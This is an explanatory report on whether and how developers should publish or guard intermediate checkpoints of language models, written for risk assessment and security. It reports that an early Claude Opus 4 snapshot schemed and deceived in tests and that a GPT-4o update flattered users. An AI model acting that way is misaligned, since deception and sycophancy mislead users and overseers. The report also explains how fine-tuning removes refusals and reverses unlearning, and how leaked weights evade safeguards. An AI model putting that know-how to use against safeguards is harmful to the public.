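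O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works against precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. They doubt it works against general tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to help with anything a user asks. Almost any text teaches a model enough language to insult someone, and a model that has rarely encountered harmful material may not learn to treat a harmful request differently from any other.

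Researchers compared two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. It was more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, with an attack score of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the unfiltered model. The researchers warn that models this small may not be a good guide to large ones.

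If they are right, filtering protects checkpoints much better against some misuses than others. It could make an early copy less useful for technical help with biological weapons, but it would do little to stop anyone from using that copy to produce spam or abuse. Filtering is harder to use against cyberattacks, since much of the relevant knowledge also makes a model good at ordinary programming.

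### Refusal training and the traces beneath it

A pretraining checkpoint has no trained refusals, but this saves only a little work for a misuser who has the weights of both the checkpoint and the final model, because a little further training can remove the final model's refusals too. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of earlier experiments in which fine-tuning removed safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps. The lack of refusals matters more to someone who can't fine-tune a model.

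Refusal training can also make two models with different training histories look equally safe. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) trained two versions each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 examples of harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Both versions refused almost every request on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

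The researchers then gave both versions the same further training on harmful answers. At all three sizes, the versions with earlier harmful training began to comply sooner. Both versions had scored equally on a refusal test, which had not shown that the safety training was easier to undo in one than in the other.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the difference inside the models. Their probe takes a model's internal state partway through an answer and lists the 20 vocabulary words closest to it. A language model then picks out the words that name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, rather than a warning. Across 800 harmful prompts, the probe found more such words on average in the versions with earlier harmful training. In one of these models, it listed "credentials" and "phishing" while the model was refusing. After 200 further harmful examples, the same words appeared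 in the model's answers.

The internal difference is small. It was largest in the model with 4 billion parameters, where it averaged 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. With a simpler method of reading the internal states, the difference shrank at the two larger model sizes and disappeared at the smallest. A model may need to represent phishing in order to recognise and refuse a phishing request, so finding a related word in its internal states doesn't prove harmful intent or even extra knowledge. Human annotators confirmed that the words were relevant to the prompts, but a language model classified each word as a harmful goal, a means or a warning.

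The experiment exposed the models to harmful material by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, whereas a developer would be more concerned about harmful text scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data. It also tested only one model family, from 2024. It therefore gives only modest support to the idea that keeping harmful material out works better than correcting for it afterwards. It shows more clearly that two checkpoints with the same refusal rate may respond quite differently to further training, which matters to anyone comparing them.

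### Unlearning leaves the earlier copies as they were

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model may try to remove it. Retraining from scratch on filtered data would be far too expensive for most developers, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that change an existing model. These methods produce a new set of weights and leave the copies already in storage unchanged.

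The checkpoint saved just before unlearning is the most valuable to a misuser because it has all of the final model's earlier training and still has the knowledge the developer tried to remove. If unlearning is the last training step, this checkpoint and the final model may be almost equally good at everything else. Earlier checkpoints will also have the knowledge if the model had learned it by then, but they will lack some of the later training.

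Unlearning is also weak protection for the final model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. This suggests that unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it, since 100 examples could hardly teach a whole subject from scratch. The update also says that filtering the pretraining data seems more robust.

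A missing unlearning step therefore makes less difference than it seems to, as with missing refusals, because a skilled person might recover the knowledge from the final model anyway. An earlier copy spares them that work, and it would still contain the knowledge even if researchers developed a method that truly erased it from the final model. Guarding or deleting copies made before unlearning thus becomes more important as unlearning improves.

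### What a pair of checkpoints reveals

Comparing copies of a model from before and after a removal can reveal what the developer removed, even when neither copy reveals it alone. The two copies should behave almost identically except on the removed material, so their differences point to it. Privacy researchers have studied this problem because people sometimes ask companies to delete their personal data from a trained model.

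In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2020), Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that comparing a language model before and after an update can expose detailed information about how the training data changed. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021), Chen and colleagues found that someone with access to versions of a model from before and after records were deleted could often tell whether a particular record was among them. In several cases, this worked better than trying to tell from the original model alone whether it had trained on the record, so deleting a person's data could make its use in training easier to detect.

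Those experiments used models much smaller than today's, and Chen and colleagues studied classifiers, not language models. Applying the results to hazardous knowledge in a large model is an inference, though the reason for the leak should still hold. Comparing the copies from before and after the removal would most help someone who doesn't know what to look for. It could show which topics the developer considered dangerous enough to remove, and the earlier copy could then supply the details.

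Most pairs of checkpoints reveal much less than this. Two of the copies that the K2-Horizon team kept for evaluation are 5,000 steps apart, and the larger model trained on about 170 billion tokens in between. The effect of any one document would be hard to find among so many changes. Copies from immediately before and after unlearning differ almost entirely because of the removal, so that pair would reveal the most if leaked.

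A developer can create a similar pair by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues published both kinds of model so that researchers could study the effect of the missing data. They considered this safe because the filtered-out knowledge was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and their models were weaker than others already available. They still withheld the documents their filter had removed.

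### Can documents or tools put the knowledge back?

A person can give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks without retraining it, either by putting a relevant document in the prompt or by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien's team tested the first method with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but according to EleutherAI, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

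Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document together. Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other against someone who can only write prompts, but much less so against someone who has the weights.

In 2025, the team played down this weakness in a footnote to their original report, arguing that a model with a search tool would add little because a person could use the same tool directly. The lead author, O'Brien (2026), now writes that this argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of the time and that today's AI agents give even skilled people a great deal of help. He considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models and thinks the original work may have painted "a too rosy picture".

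The objection is weaker for early checkpoints than for late ones, because models learn the abilities needed to use a document at different times. In tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, models learned to extract facts from a passage fairly early in pretraining, so even an early copy could probably answer a simple question about a text it was given. The skills needed to search for the right papers, compare them and turn them into a workable plan come mostly from mid-training and post-training. A copy like Trinity-Large-TrueBase also can't take in much text at once. For now, people using such a copy would have to do most of this work themselves, and the old footnote's argument still largely applies.

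A copy from late in post-training can do much more of that work itself. Filtering would then protect mainly against people who can't find the right documents or don't know which to trust. This protection is still useful because published papers often leave out practical laboratory knowledge, and a novice may not notice the gap.

A very capable model might not need the documents that filtering removes. One commenter on O'Brien's work on the forum LessWrong argued that a model could work out the missing knowledge from general science, and that only a loss of general ability would prevent this. The tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters don't settle the question. O'Brien notes that Anthropic reached similar results on filtering with different methods, while OpenAI reported negative results. He doesn't expect even aggressive filtering to hold up as models improve. Developers now teach extended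 reasoning mostly in post-training, so the ability to work out missing knowledge should be a greater danger in the final model and the checkpoints just before it than in a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

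## How do developers decide whether to publish a checkpoint?

Developers who publish intermediate checkpoints mostly do so to help researchers, and those who withhold them have rarely given a reason. Before releasing an open-weight model, a few developers now test how dangerous malicious users could make it, but they test the version they plan to release or one very close to it. No developer seems to have published a misuse test of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining. Developers who publish one therefore rely on the assumption that if the final model is safe enough to release, earlier checkpoints are too. This assumption is usually true when the final weights are public, but much less reliable when the final model is closed.

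### What developers have published, and why

These are some of the main public series.

| Model family | Year | Largest model | Intermediate checkpoints published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 12 billion parameters | 154 for each of 16 models |
| Amber (LLM360) | 2023 | 7 billion | 360 |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | 7 billion | More than 500 |
| K2 (LLM360) | 2025 | 65 billion | 140 |
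| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | 400 billion | One from the middle of pretraining |
| K2-Horizon (Institute of Foundation Models) | 2026 | 379 billion | 380 across six models |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia so that people could study training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain that most earlier research on how models develop used models or checkpoints that outsiders couldn't examine. They trained every model on the same data in the same order, so researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then. Among the older families they compared, GPT-Neo offered at least 30 checkpoints of every model, BLOOM at least 8, and Meta's OPT at least 2.

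When Meta released OPT in 2022, it published the models with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the 175-billion-parameter version to researchers on request. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* gives the company's reasons for the release as a whole, which were to let more people do reproducible research and to bring more voices into the debate about the ethics of such models.

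Publishing checkpoints became less common as models improved. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023) compared 14 earlier models and found that seven had public intermediate checkpoints, but none of the four released between July and November 2023 (Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Yi) did. The paper argues that researchers who have only the final weights must either work with limited evidence or pay to train a model from scratch. Someone intending misuse could also resume training from a checkpoint saved halfway through pretraining, as the paper suggests someone building a medical or legal model could do.

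Other developers gave similar reasons. *Crystal* (2024), also from LLM360, adds that without public checkpoints, only groups rich enough to pretrain a model can study training in detail. *LLM360 K2* (2025) says the team understands the risks of open-source models and will keep looking for the right approach. *OLMo* (2024) says its release is meant to encourage open research and save others from duplicating work. *Zamba* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint for every 2,500 training steps, and it encourages groups training frontier models to consider doing the same.

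Developers who want recognition for openness have a further incentive to publish. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) reserves its top class for models whose developers publish checkpoints and, where applicable, optimiser states from "key intermediate stages of training". That wording doesn't require them to publish every checkpoint they saved.

In March 2024, xAI published the 314-billion-parameter model Grok-1 as it stood at the end of pretraining. In its announcement, xAI described Grok-1 as a raw base model that had not been fine-tuned for dialogue, and gave no reason for publishing it.

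### Arcee AI's decision to publish TrueBase

In 2026 Arcee AI published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a single checkpoint from the middle of a training run, alongside two later versions. The company said most "base" models have already trained on some instruction data, so researchers can't use them to see what a model learns from ordinary text alone. TrueBase has trained on no instruction data, and Arcee AI hoped researchers would probe it as a baseline and compare it with later versions.

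In its model card, Arcee AI suggests fine-tuning the checkpoint for specialised subjects, and the licence allows anyone to modify it and use it commercially. The company warns that the checkpoint is "Not aligned for safety" and that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing and expertise. Neither the card nor the announcement mentions a misuse test, though the company may have run one without reporting it.

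The lack of a published test probably matters little, because anyone who wanted a capable model could download the later versions instead. The lightly post-trained Trinity-Large-Preview scored 87% on the MMLU exam and 63% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 78% and 41% for TrueBase, though the test set-ups may differ. Publishing TrueBase without tests would have been much harder to defend if the later versions had been kept private.

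Published checkpoints have also become much larger. TrueBase has about 33 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model and was trained on about 33 times as much text, though the difference in compute is smaller than those figures suggest because TrueBase uses only 13 billion of its parameters for each token. A half-trained Pythia model gave people little reason to worry about misuse, but some future releases will.

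### Developers that publish only finished models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two finished open-weight models, called gpt-oss, but no base model or earlier checkpoints. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI assessed the danger of releasing the finished models, but gives no reason for leaving out the earlier versions.

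DeepSeek's practice has varied. It published intermediate checkpoints of its 7- and 67-billion-parameter language models to support wider research. Later, in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?*, the user RylanSchaeffer asked for a model's intermediate checkpoints, and the full reply was "We don't have plans for this release." Nothing public links either decision to a concern about misuse.

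Sun and Dredze noted in *Amuro and Char* that only a small share of language models come with public intermediate checkpoints, and they called on developers to release more.

### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised against deploying an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, even inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. This is the best-known case of such advice, and the concern was the model's own conduct rather than how people might misuse it. Anthropic included the advice in the model's system card and released a later version after further training.

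In that case, Anthropic was deciding whether to let the snapshot act on Anthropic's own servers and under its supervision. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so releasing them was not an option. But the same system card reports that earlier versions would often follow harmful instructions from whoever set them up, a problem Anthropic says it largely fixed before release. Anyone who obtained one of those versions would have had a capable model without the fix.

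### Capability tests and worst-case fine-tuning

A capability test measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, usually with questions or practical tasks that human experts have also attempted. Developers of closed models have run such tests on late snapshots, as the SecureBio results for GPT-5.5 show. But the scores published with open checkpoints cover ordinary subjects. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested all 360 Amber checkpoints on four general benchmarks, and Arcee AI published 16 scores for TrueBase, none from a test of dangerous capabilities.

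Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, so Wallace and colleagues ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

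After fine-tuning, the model refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general ability in science. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned version scored higher. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

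The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

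Fine-tuning added much less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored 0% unless it received hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too early.

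The small gains with gpt-oss may not carry over to earlier checkpoints. The team expected only modest improvement because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A pretraining checkpoint has had none, so the same effort could improve it far more, though from a lower starting point.

Wallace and colleagues ran this test on a "near-final checkpoint" and said its abilities were similar to those of the released model, so in one sense it was already a test of an intermediate checkpoint. But OpenAI used the checkpoint to judge whether the later model was safe to publish, while a developer publishing a checkpoint needs to know whether the checkpoint itself is safe. Testing the earlier version in place of the later one was reasonable because the two were so close. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

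Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar study in 2026 for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by the company and four outside organisations, followed by fine-tuning that made the models comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no more help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than other open-weight models did. The post doesn't include the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. It also doesn't discuss intermediate checkpoints.

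Tests like these are still uncommon, even for finished models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models. The documentation for six described some effort to select safer training data, but only gpt-oss came with a report of deliberate attempts to make the model dangerous. Developers may have run tests they didn't report. None of the paper's 16 open problems is specifically about intermediate checkpoints.

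### Comparison with models people can already download

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk in their decisions. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but would not add substantially to it. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

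Thinking Machines treats this comparison as necessary but not sufficient. A new model may be no more capable than existing ones but still be easier to use or customise, which could give more people dangerous abilities. By that standard, most pretraining checkpoints look fairly safe, since they are less capable than later versions and harder to use.

A developer could fairly easily apply the test to a checkpoint, but none seems to have done so in a published release decision. The result may also change within months.

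Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Casper and colleagues had cited estimates of 6 to 12 months. These figures show how quickly a risk assessment can go out of date, though they don't establish a precise trend because the methods differ.

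If the lag stays at three months, a checkpoint as capable as today's best public closed model will lose most of its marginal risk in about three months, when open-weight models match it. A weaker checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may have no advantage over open-weight models to begin with. However, Raschka's estimate comes from general benchmarks, and open-weight models may be further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Leading companies also have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and a checkpoint of one of those would keep its advantage for longer.

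A serious flaw in comparing each release only with previous ones is that small increases in risk can add up. If each new model may score 3 points higher than the best public one on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases can raise the highest public score by 30 points without any of them breaking this rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Comparing only with previous releases also treats a checkpoint as harmless if it adds nothing to what people can already download, even if the available models are dangerous.

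### Opening access in stages

A developer has options between keeping a model private and letting everyone download it. Thinking Machines proposes starting with monitored access through the developer's servers, then letting users fine-tune the model there without receiving the weights. Vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals before the public gets the weights. The developer would widen access only when evidence from earlier stages supported it, and might never release the weights to the public.

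Other proposals are similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends audits in which testers have full access to the model and can fine-tune it, and lists not releasing high-risk systems as one option. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel; written July 2025, posted February 2026) proposes making a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain fully open. For the riskiest models with clear scientific value, approved researchers could download the weights under rules like those for sensitive medical databases, or work with the model in a closed environment without handling the weights directly.

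Casper and colleagues found no report of a staged release for any of the ten language-model families they surveyed. No developer seems to have released a pretraining checkpoint in stages either. Developers of closed models give testers early access to snapshots, but they do so to help decide about the finished product. Meta came closer to a staged release when it offered OPT-175B on request, though that was the finished model.

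Staged access could suit checkpoints better than finished models. The main users of a checkpoint are researchers, who might accept an application process, while a finished model has customers who want to build it into products. The researchers would need to inspect the model's internals, since text output alone would be useless for much of their work.

The main drawback of vetting is that it tends to favour established institutions. LLM360 began publishing checkpoints partly to help groups with few resources, and those groups might find it hardest to get approval. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat a study if the developer later closes the programme.

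### When a final model's clearance covers its checkpoints

A developer who has judged a final model safe enough to release can sometimes infer that its earlier checkpoints are safe too, depending on why the final model passed. If it lacks dangerous abilities even after determined fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoints probably lack them as well, because they are less capable. But a pass that relied on the model refusing harmful requests or on the developer monitoring users is almost no evidence that a checkpoint without those protections is safe.

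#### If the final weights are public

Let reach mean the most dangerous ability someone can get from a copy of a model with a given budget for prompting and further training. When the final weights are already public, a checkpoint adds:

added reach = the larger of 0 and (reach of the checkpoint − reach of the final model)

Publishing a checkpoint usually adds no misuse risk beyond that of the final model, because the final model has had more training and its refusals are easy to remove. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their refusals removed.

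For the final model's clearance to cover a checkpoint, several conditions have to hold:

- The developer tested the final model after worst-case fine-tuning, and not only as released.
- No later stage of training removed dangerous knowledge that the checkpoint still has.
- Later training didn't make the model worse at the dangerous task or harder to adapt to it.
- The checkpoints don't offer more in combination than the final model does by itself.

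The gpt-oss results show why the first condition matters. A developer who looked only at the released model's 0% on the biological threat questions would have learned nothing about how a copy that never refused would perform. The fine-tuned version's score is a much better measure of what the model can do.

Unlearning most clearly violates the second condition, because the checkpoint saved just before it still has the knowledge. Filtering the data from the start of training avoids this problem. OpenAI, for example, roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, though Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

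The third condition can fail in smaller ways, for instance when annealing or very long pretraining makes a model slightly harder to fine-tune. The measured differences are a few per cent, so they would matter mainly for a final model that had barely passed. A developer could allow for them by requiring a safety margin.

The last condition concerns the whole series. Averaging several un-annealed checkpoints can produce a better model than any one of them, though probably not a better one than a final model with much more training. A series may also reveal more private information. Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that Amber's checkpoints had memorised their most recent training text much better than earlier text. Someone with all 360 checkpoints could perhaps recover passages that the final model no longer reproduces.

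#### If the final model is closed

A closed model may pass its developer's review because of protections that aren't part of the weights. The company can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Approval that depends on these controls can't extend to an earlier checkpoint that someone runs on their own computers.

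If a developer clears a closed model because it lacks dangerous abilities, that clearance can still extend to earlier checkpoints. If the model stays well below the dangerous level after the developer has fine-tuned it as hard as it can, its earlier checkpoints should also be below that level, with the same exceptions as for a public model. But the leading companies are becoming less able to make this argument. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and was relying on safeguards to release it.

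The right comparison for a closed model's checkpoint is with the best model that outsiders can already use freely:

added reach = the larger of 0 and (reach of the checkpoint − reach of the best open-weight model)

The developer's own final model doesn't appear in this formula, because people can't download it and remove its protections. A checkpoint could be far weaker than that model and still give people something new.

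A developer that publishes checkpoints during a training run cannot yet rely on tests of the final model, even if it intends to release the final weights. Its release plans may also change late. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed its open-weight release in July 2025, citing safety concerns. If OpenAI had already published checkpoints from the same run, delaying the final model would have offered much less protection. Developers can avoid this risk by waiting until the final model has passed its tests, which delays researchers' access by a few months.

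### What researchers gain

Some questions about training are almost impossible to answer with only a finished model. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to study when a model's accuracy on a task starts to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in its training data. The connection appeared after about 45% of training in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but was largely absent in smaller ones. They also reran the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones, which reduced a measure of gender bias.

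Researchers still rely on these older releases. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal states into words, used 32 checkpoints from each of several Pythia and OLMo 2 models. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, used 66 from the same two families. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used public checkpoints to track changes inside models during pretraining and post-training, and found the same three phases of pretraining at different depths of the network.

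Public checkpoints also allow independent audits. Outsiders who have the training data as well can check what a model had read when it acquired a particular ability or bias. Liu, Qiao and colleagues measured memorisation in Amber and found that the model could reproduce more than 1% of the sampled passages exactly when given the preceding 32 tokens. Safety researchers could use the same method to learn when models acquire hazardous knowledge.

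However, checkpoints have limits as scientific evidence. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints from the middle of longer runs with models whose full training schedule was planned for 20 or 40 billion tokens. The mid-run checkpoints consistently did worse on general tests and mathematics after the same amount of data. The paper warns against treating a mid-run checkpoint as equivalent to a fully trained smaller model.

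Supporters of open weights also argue that they help defenders. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. The defensive argument is much weaker for a partially trained checkpoint, since a defender would normally choose the finished model.

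### How much testing would be enough

Casper and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Taking down a published checkpoint would slow its spread but not stop it.

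A developer that publishes many checkpoints also has many versions to assess. If a worst-case fine-tuning test cost $1 million per checkpoint, the low end of the attacker budgets Wallace and colleagues assumed, testing all 380 K2-Horizon checkpoints would cost $380 million. No developer would pay that, and most of the tests would add little information, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same.

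A developer could instead test the few checkpoints most likely to break the conditions for relying on the final model's clearance, such as the last one before annealing, the last one before any unlearning, and those on either side of a major change in the training data. A combination of several un-annealed checkpoints is also worth testing. Including the final model, this might take five or six tests. If every model tested stayed well below the dangerous level, the developer would have good grounds for publishing the rest, though nobody has yet shown that such sampling is reliable.

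Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that a developer can build into the weights to identify a model and its descendants. A watermark added at the end of training would be missing from every earlier checkpoint, so a developer who planned to publish checkpoints would have to watermark each one or add the watermark much earlier in training. Ordinary fine-tuning or compression can also make existing watermarks undetectable, so they might help to trace a careless user but probably not a determined one.

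## What protects the checkpoints that developers withhold?

Withheld checkpoints depend mostly on ordinary computer security: how many copies exist, who can reach them, and whether anyone would notice a theft. Laws and company policies rarely mention intermediate checkpoints by name. The most detailed public rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice, which covers stored copies of unreleased weights but has an exemption that could exclude many partially trained models. How any of these rules apply to checkpoints is partly guesswork, since no regulator or court seems to have ruled on the question.

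### Early versions that have already got out

In June 2023 Stability AI gave researchers the weights of SDXL 0.9, a preview of its next image generator, under a research-only licence. Within weeks, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Stability AI published the finished version, SDXL 1.0, in late July, so the leak gave the public access less than a month early and probably added little risk.

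In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, made by further training Meta's Llama 2, and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was compressed and, according to Mensch, watermarked. Hobbyists still converted it back into a trainable format and published altered versions.

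The most recent case involves a service provider, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers and discovered an intrusion on October 6, 2026. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks at first found no evidence of access to customers' models, but later corrected this and reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a small number of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), which summarizes the company's notice, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers.

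A second intrusion followed on October 23 and 24. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and ran their own workload on Fireworks' development computers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks notified customers of this breach on November 9. Accounts differ on when the intruders reached the unfinished models. UNN links the models to the first breach, while 杨 lists them among the combined losses from both.

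None of these reports establishes how many models were involved or whether the intruders kept copies. Many Fireworks customers fine-tune open-weight models, so the unfinished models may have been partly fine-tuned versions of ones anyone can download. If so, the loss would be mainly commercial. Fireworks believes the attackers wanted to use its customers' AI access without paying for it, which suggests they came across the weights by chance.

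Mistral had trusted an outside company with the weights, and one employee there leaked them. The Fireworks customers' models were exposed through a supplier, and the second breach came through a supplier's supplier. Fireworks also took a month to report that the first notice had been incomplete. A developer that keeps checkpoints with other companies may not know for weeks which copies an intruder has reached.

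No one seems to have publicly reported the theft of a pretraining checkpoint from a leading developer. This is weak evidence of good security, because a careful thief would leave few traces and a company might not disclose a theft.

### Why checkpoints are harder to guard than one final file

A company can let people use a finished model through its servers while giving almost nobody access to the weights. But people who work with checkpoints often need the files themselves. Engineers reload them after crashes, post-training teams start new runs from them, and researchers inspect their internals. Each group may use different software, much of which changes from week to week.

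There are also more copies to protect. The K2-Horizon team kept about 90 checkpoints from its largest model's pretraining and copied completed ones to cloud storage, so many of them existed in at least two places. Sharing checkpoints with outside testers and contractors can add more locations.

Suppose that each of 90 copies had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be

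1 − (1 − 0.001)^90 ≈ 8.6%

The 0.1% risk for each file and the independence between files are both assumptions. If all 90 files sit in one storage account with the same permissions, they will probably either all leak or all stay safe, and the total risk will be much closer to 0.1%. The number of separate storage locations and people with access therefore matters more than the number of files.

Theft is also harder to spot during training. Training software writes a full checkpoint at every save, which for a 400-billion-parameter model is seven times the size of the weights alone. An 800 GB transfer out of a server that normally sends only text would look suspicious, but on a training cluster it could pass for a routine backup.

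Limiting how fast data can leave the network helps protect checkpoints if the limit is strict. An 800 GB checkpoint takes 1.8 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second, and more than a week at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They are harder to apply where checkpoints are regularly backed up to off-site cloud storage, because the backups need an exception that a thief may also be able to use.

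### RAND's security levels

The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers with roughly the resources shown for that level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
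|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About ten experts, $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

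Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access the weights. They also recommend running programmes against insider threats, hiring testers to attack the systems, and using confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. They thought developers could not reach SL5 at the time and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

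Keeping copies in few places and limiting access are the hardest of these recommendations to follow during training. One solution is to let staff test a checkpoint through an internal service without giving them the file. Anthropic's security plans, first published in October 2024 and kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include research tools "without direct access to model weights". Anyone who needs direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to store fake weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them.

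A half-trained copy of a leading model could cost many millions of dollars to finish training, so it would be most useful to states and large companies and much less useful to amateurs and ordinary criminals. Security at SL3 would mostly keep out the attackers with the least use for such a copy. A copy from late in post-training needs little or no further work and would be useful to nearly any thief, so stopping weaker attackers matters more for these copies.

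### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones.

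The table applies its main rules to a copy saved halfway through pretraining a leading closed model.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Effect on the half-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Protection over the whole lifecycle | Secure the model until its weights are public or securely deleted | Protection starts during training and continues after the final model's launch |
| Register | Keep a secure record of every device and location that stores weights | Backups and copies held by contractors should be on it |
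| Encryption | Encrypt weights in transit and in storage, as appropriate | A stolen disk or intercepted file should be unreadable without the key |
| Lighter tests | Run simpler tests at chosen points in development | The copy gets a test only if one of those points falls near it |
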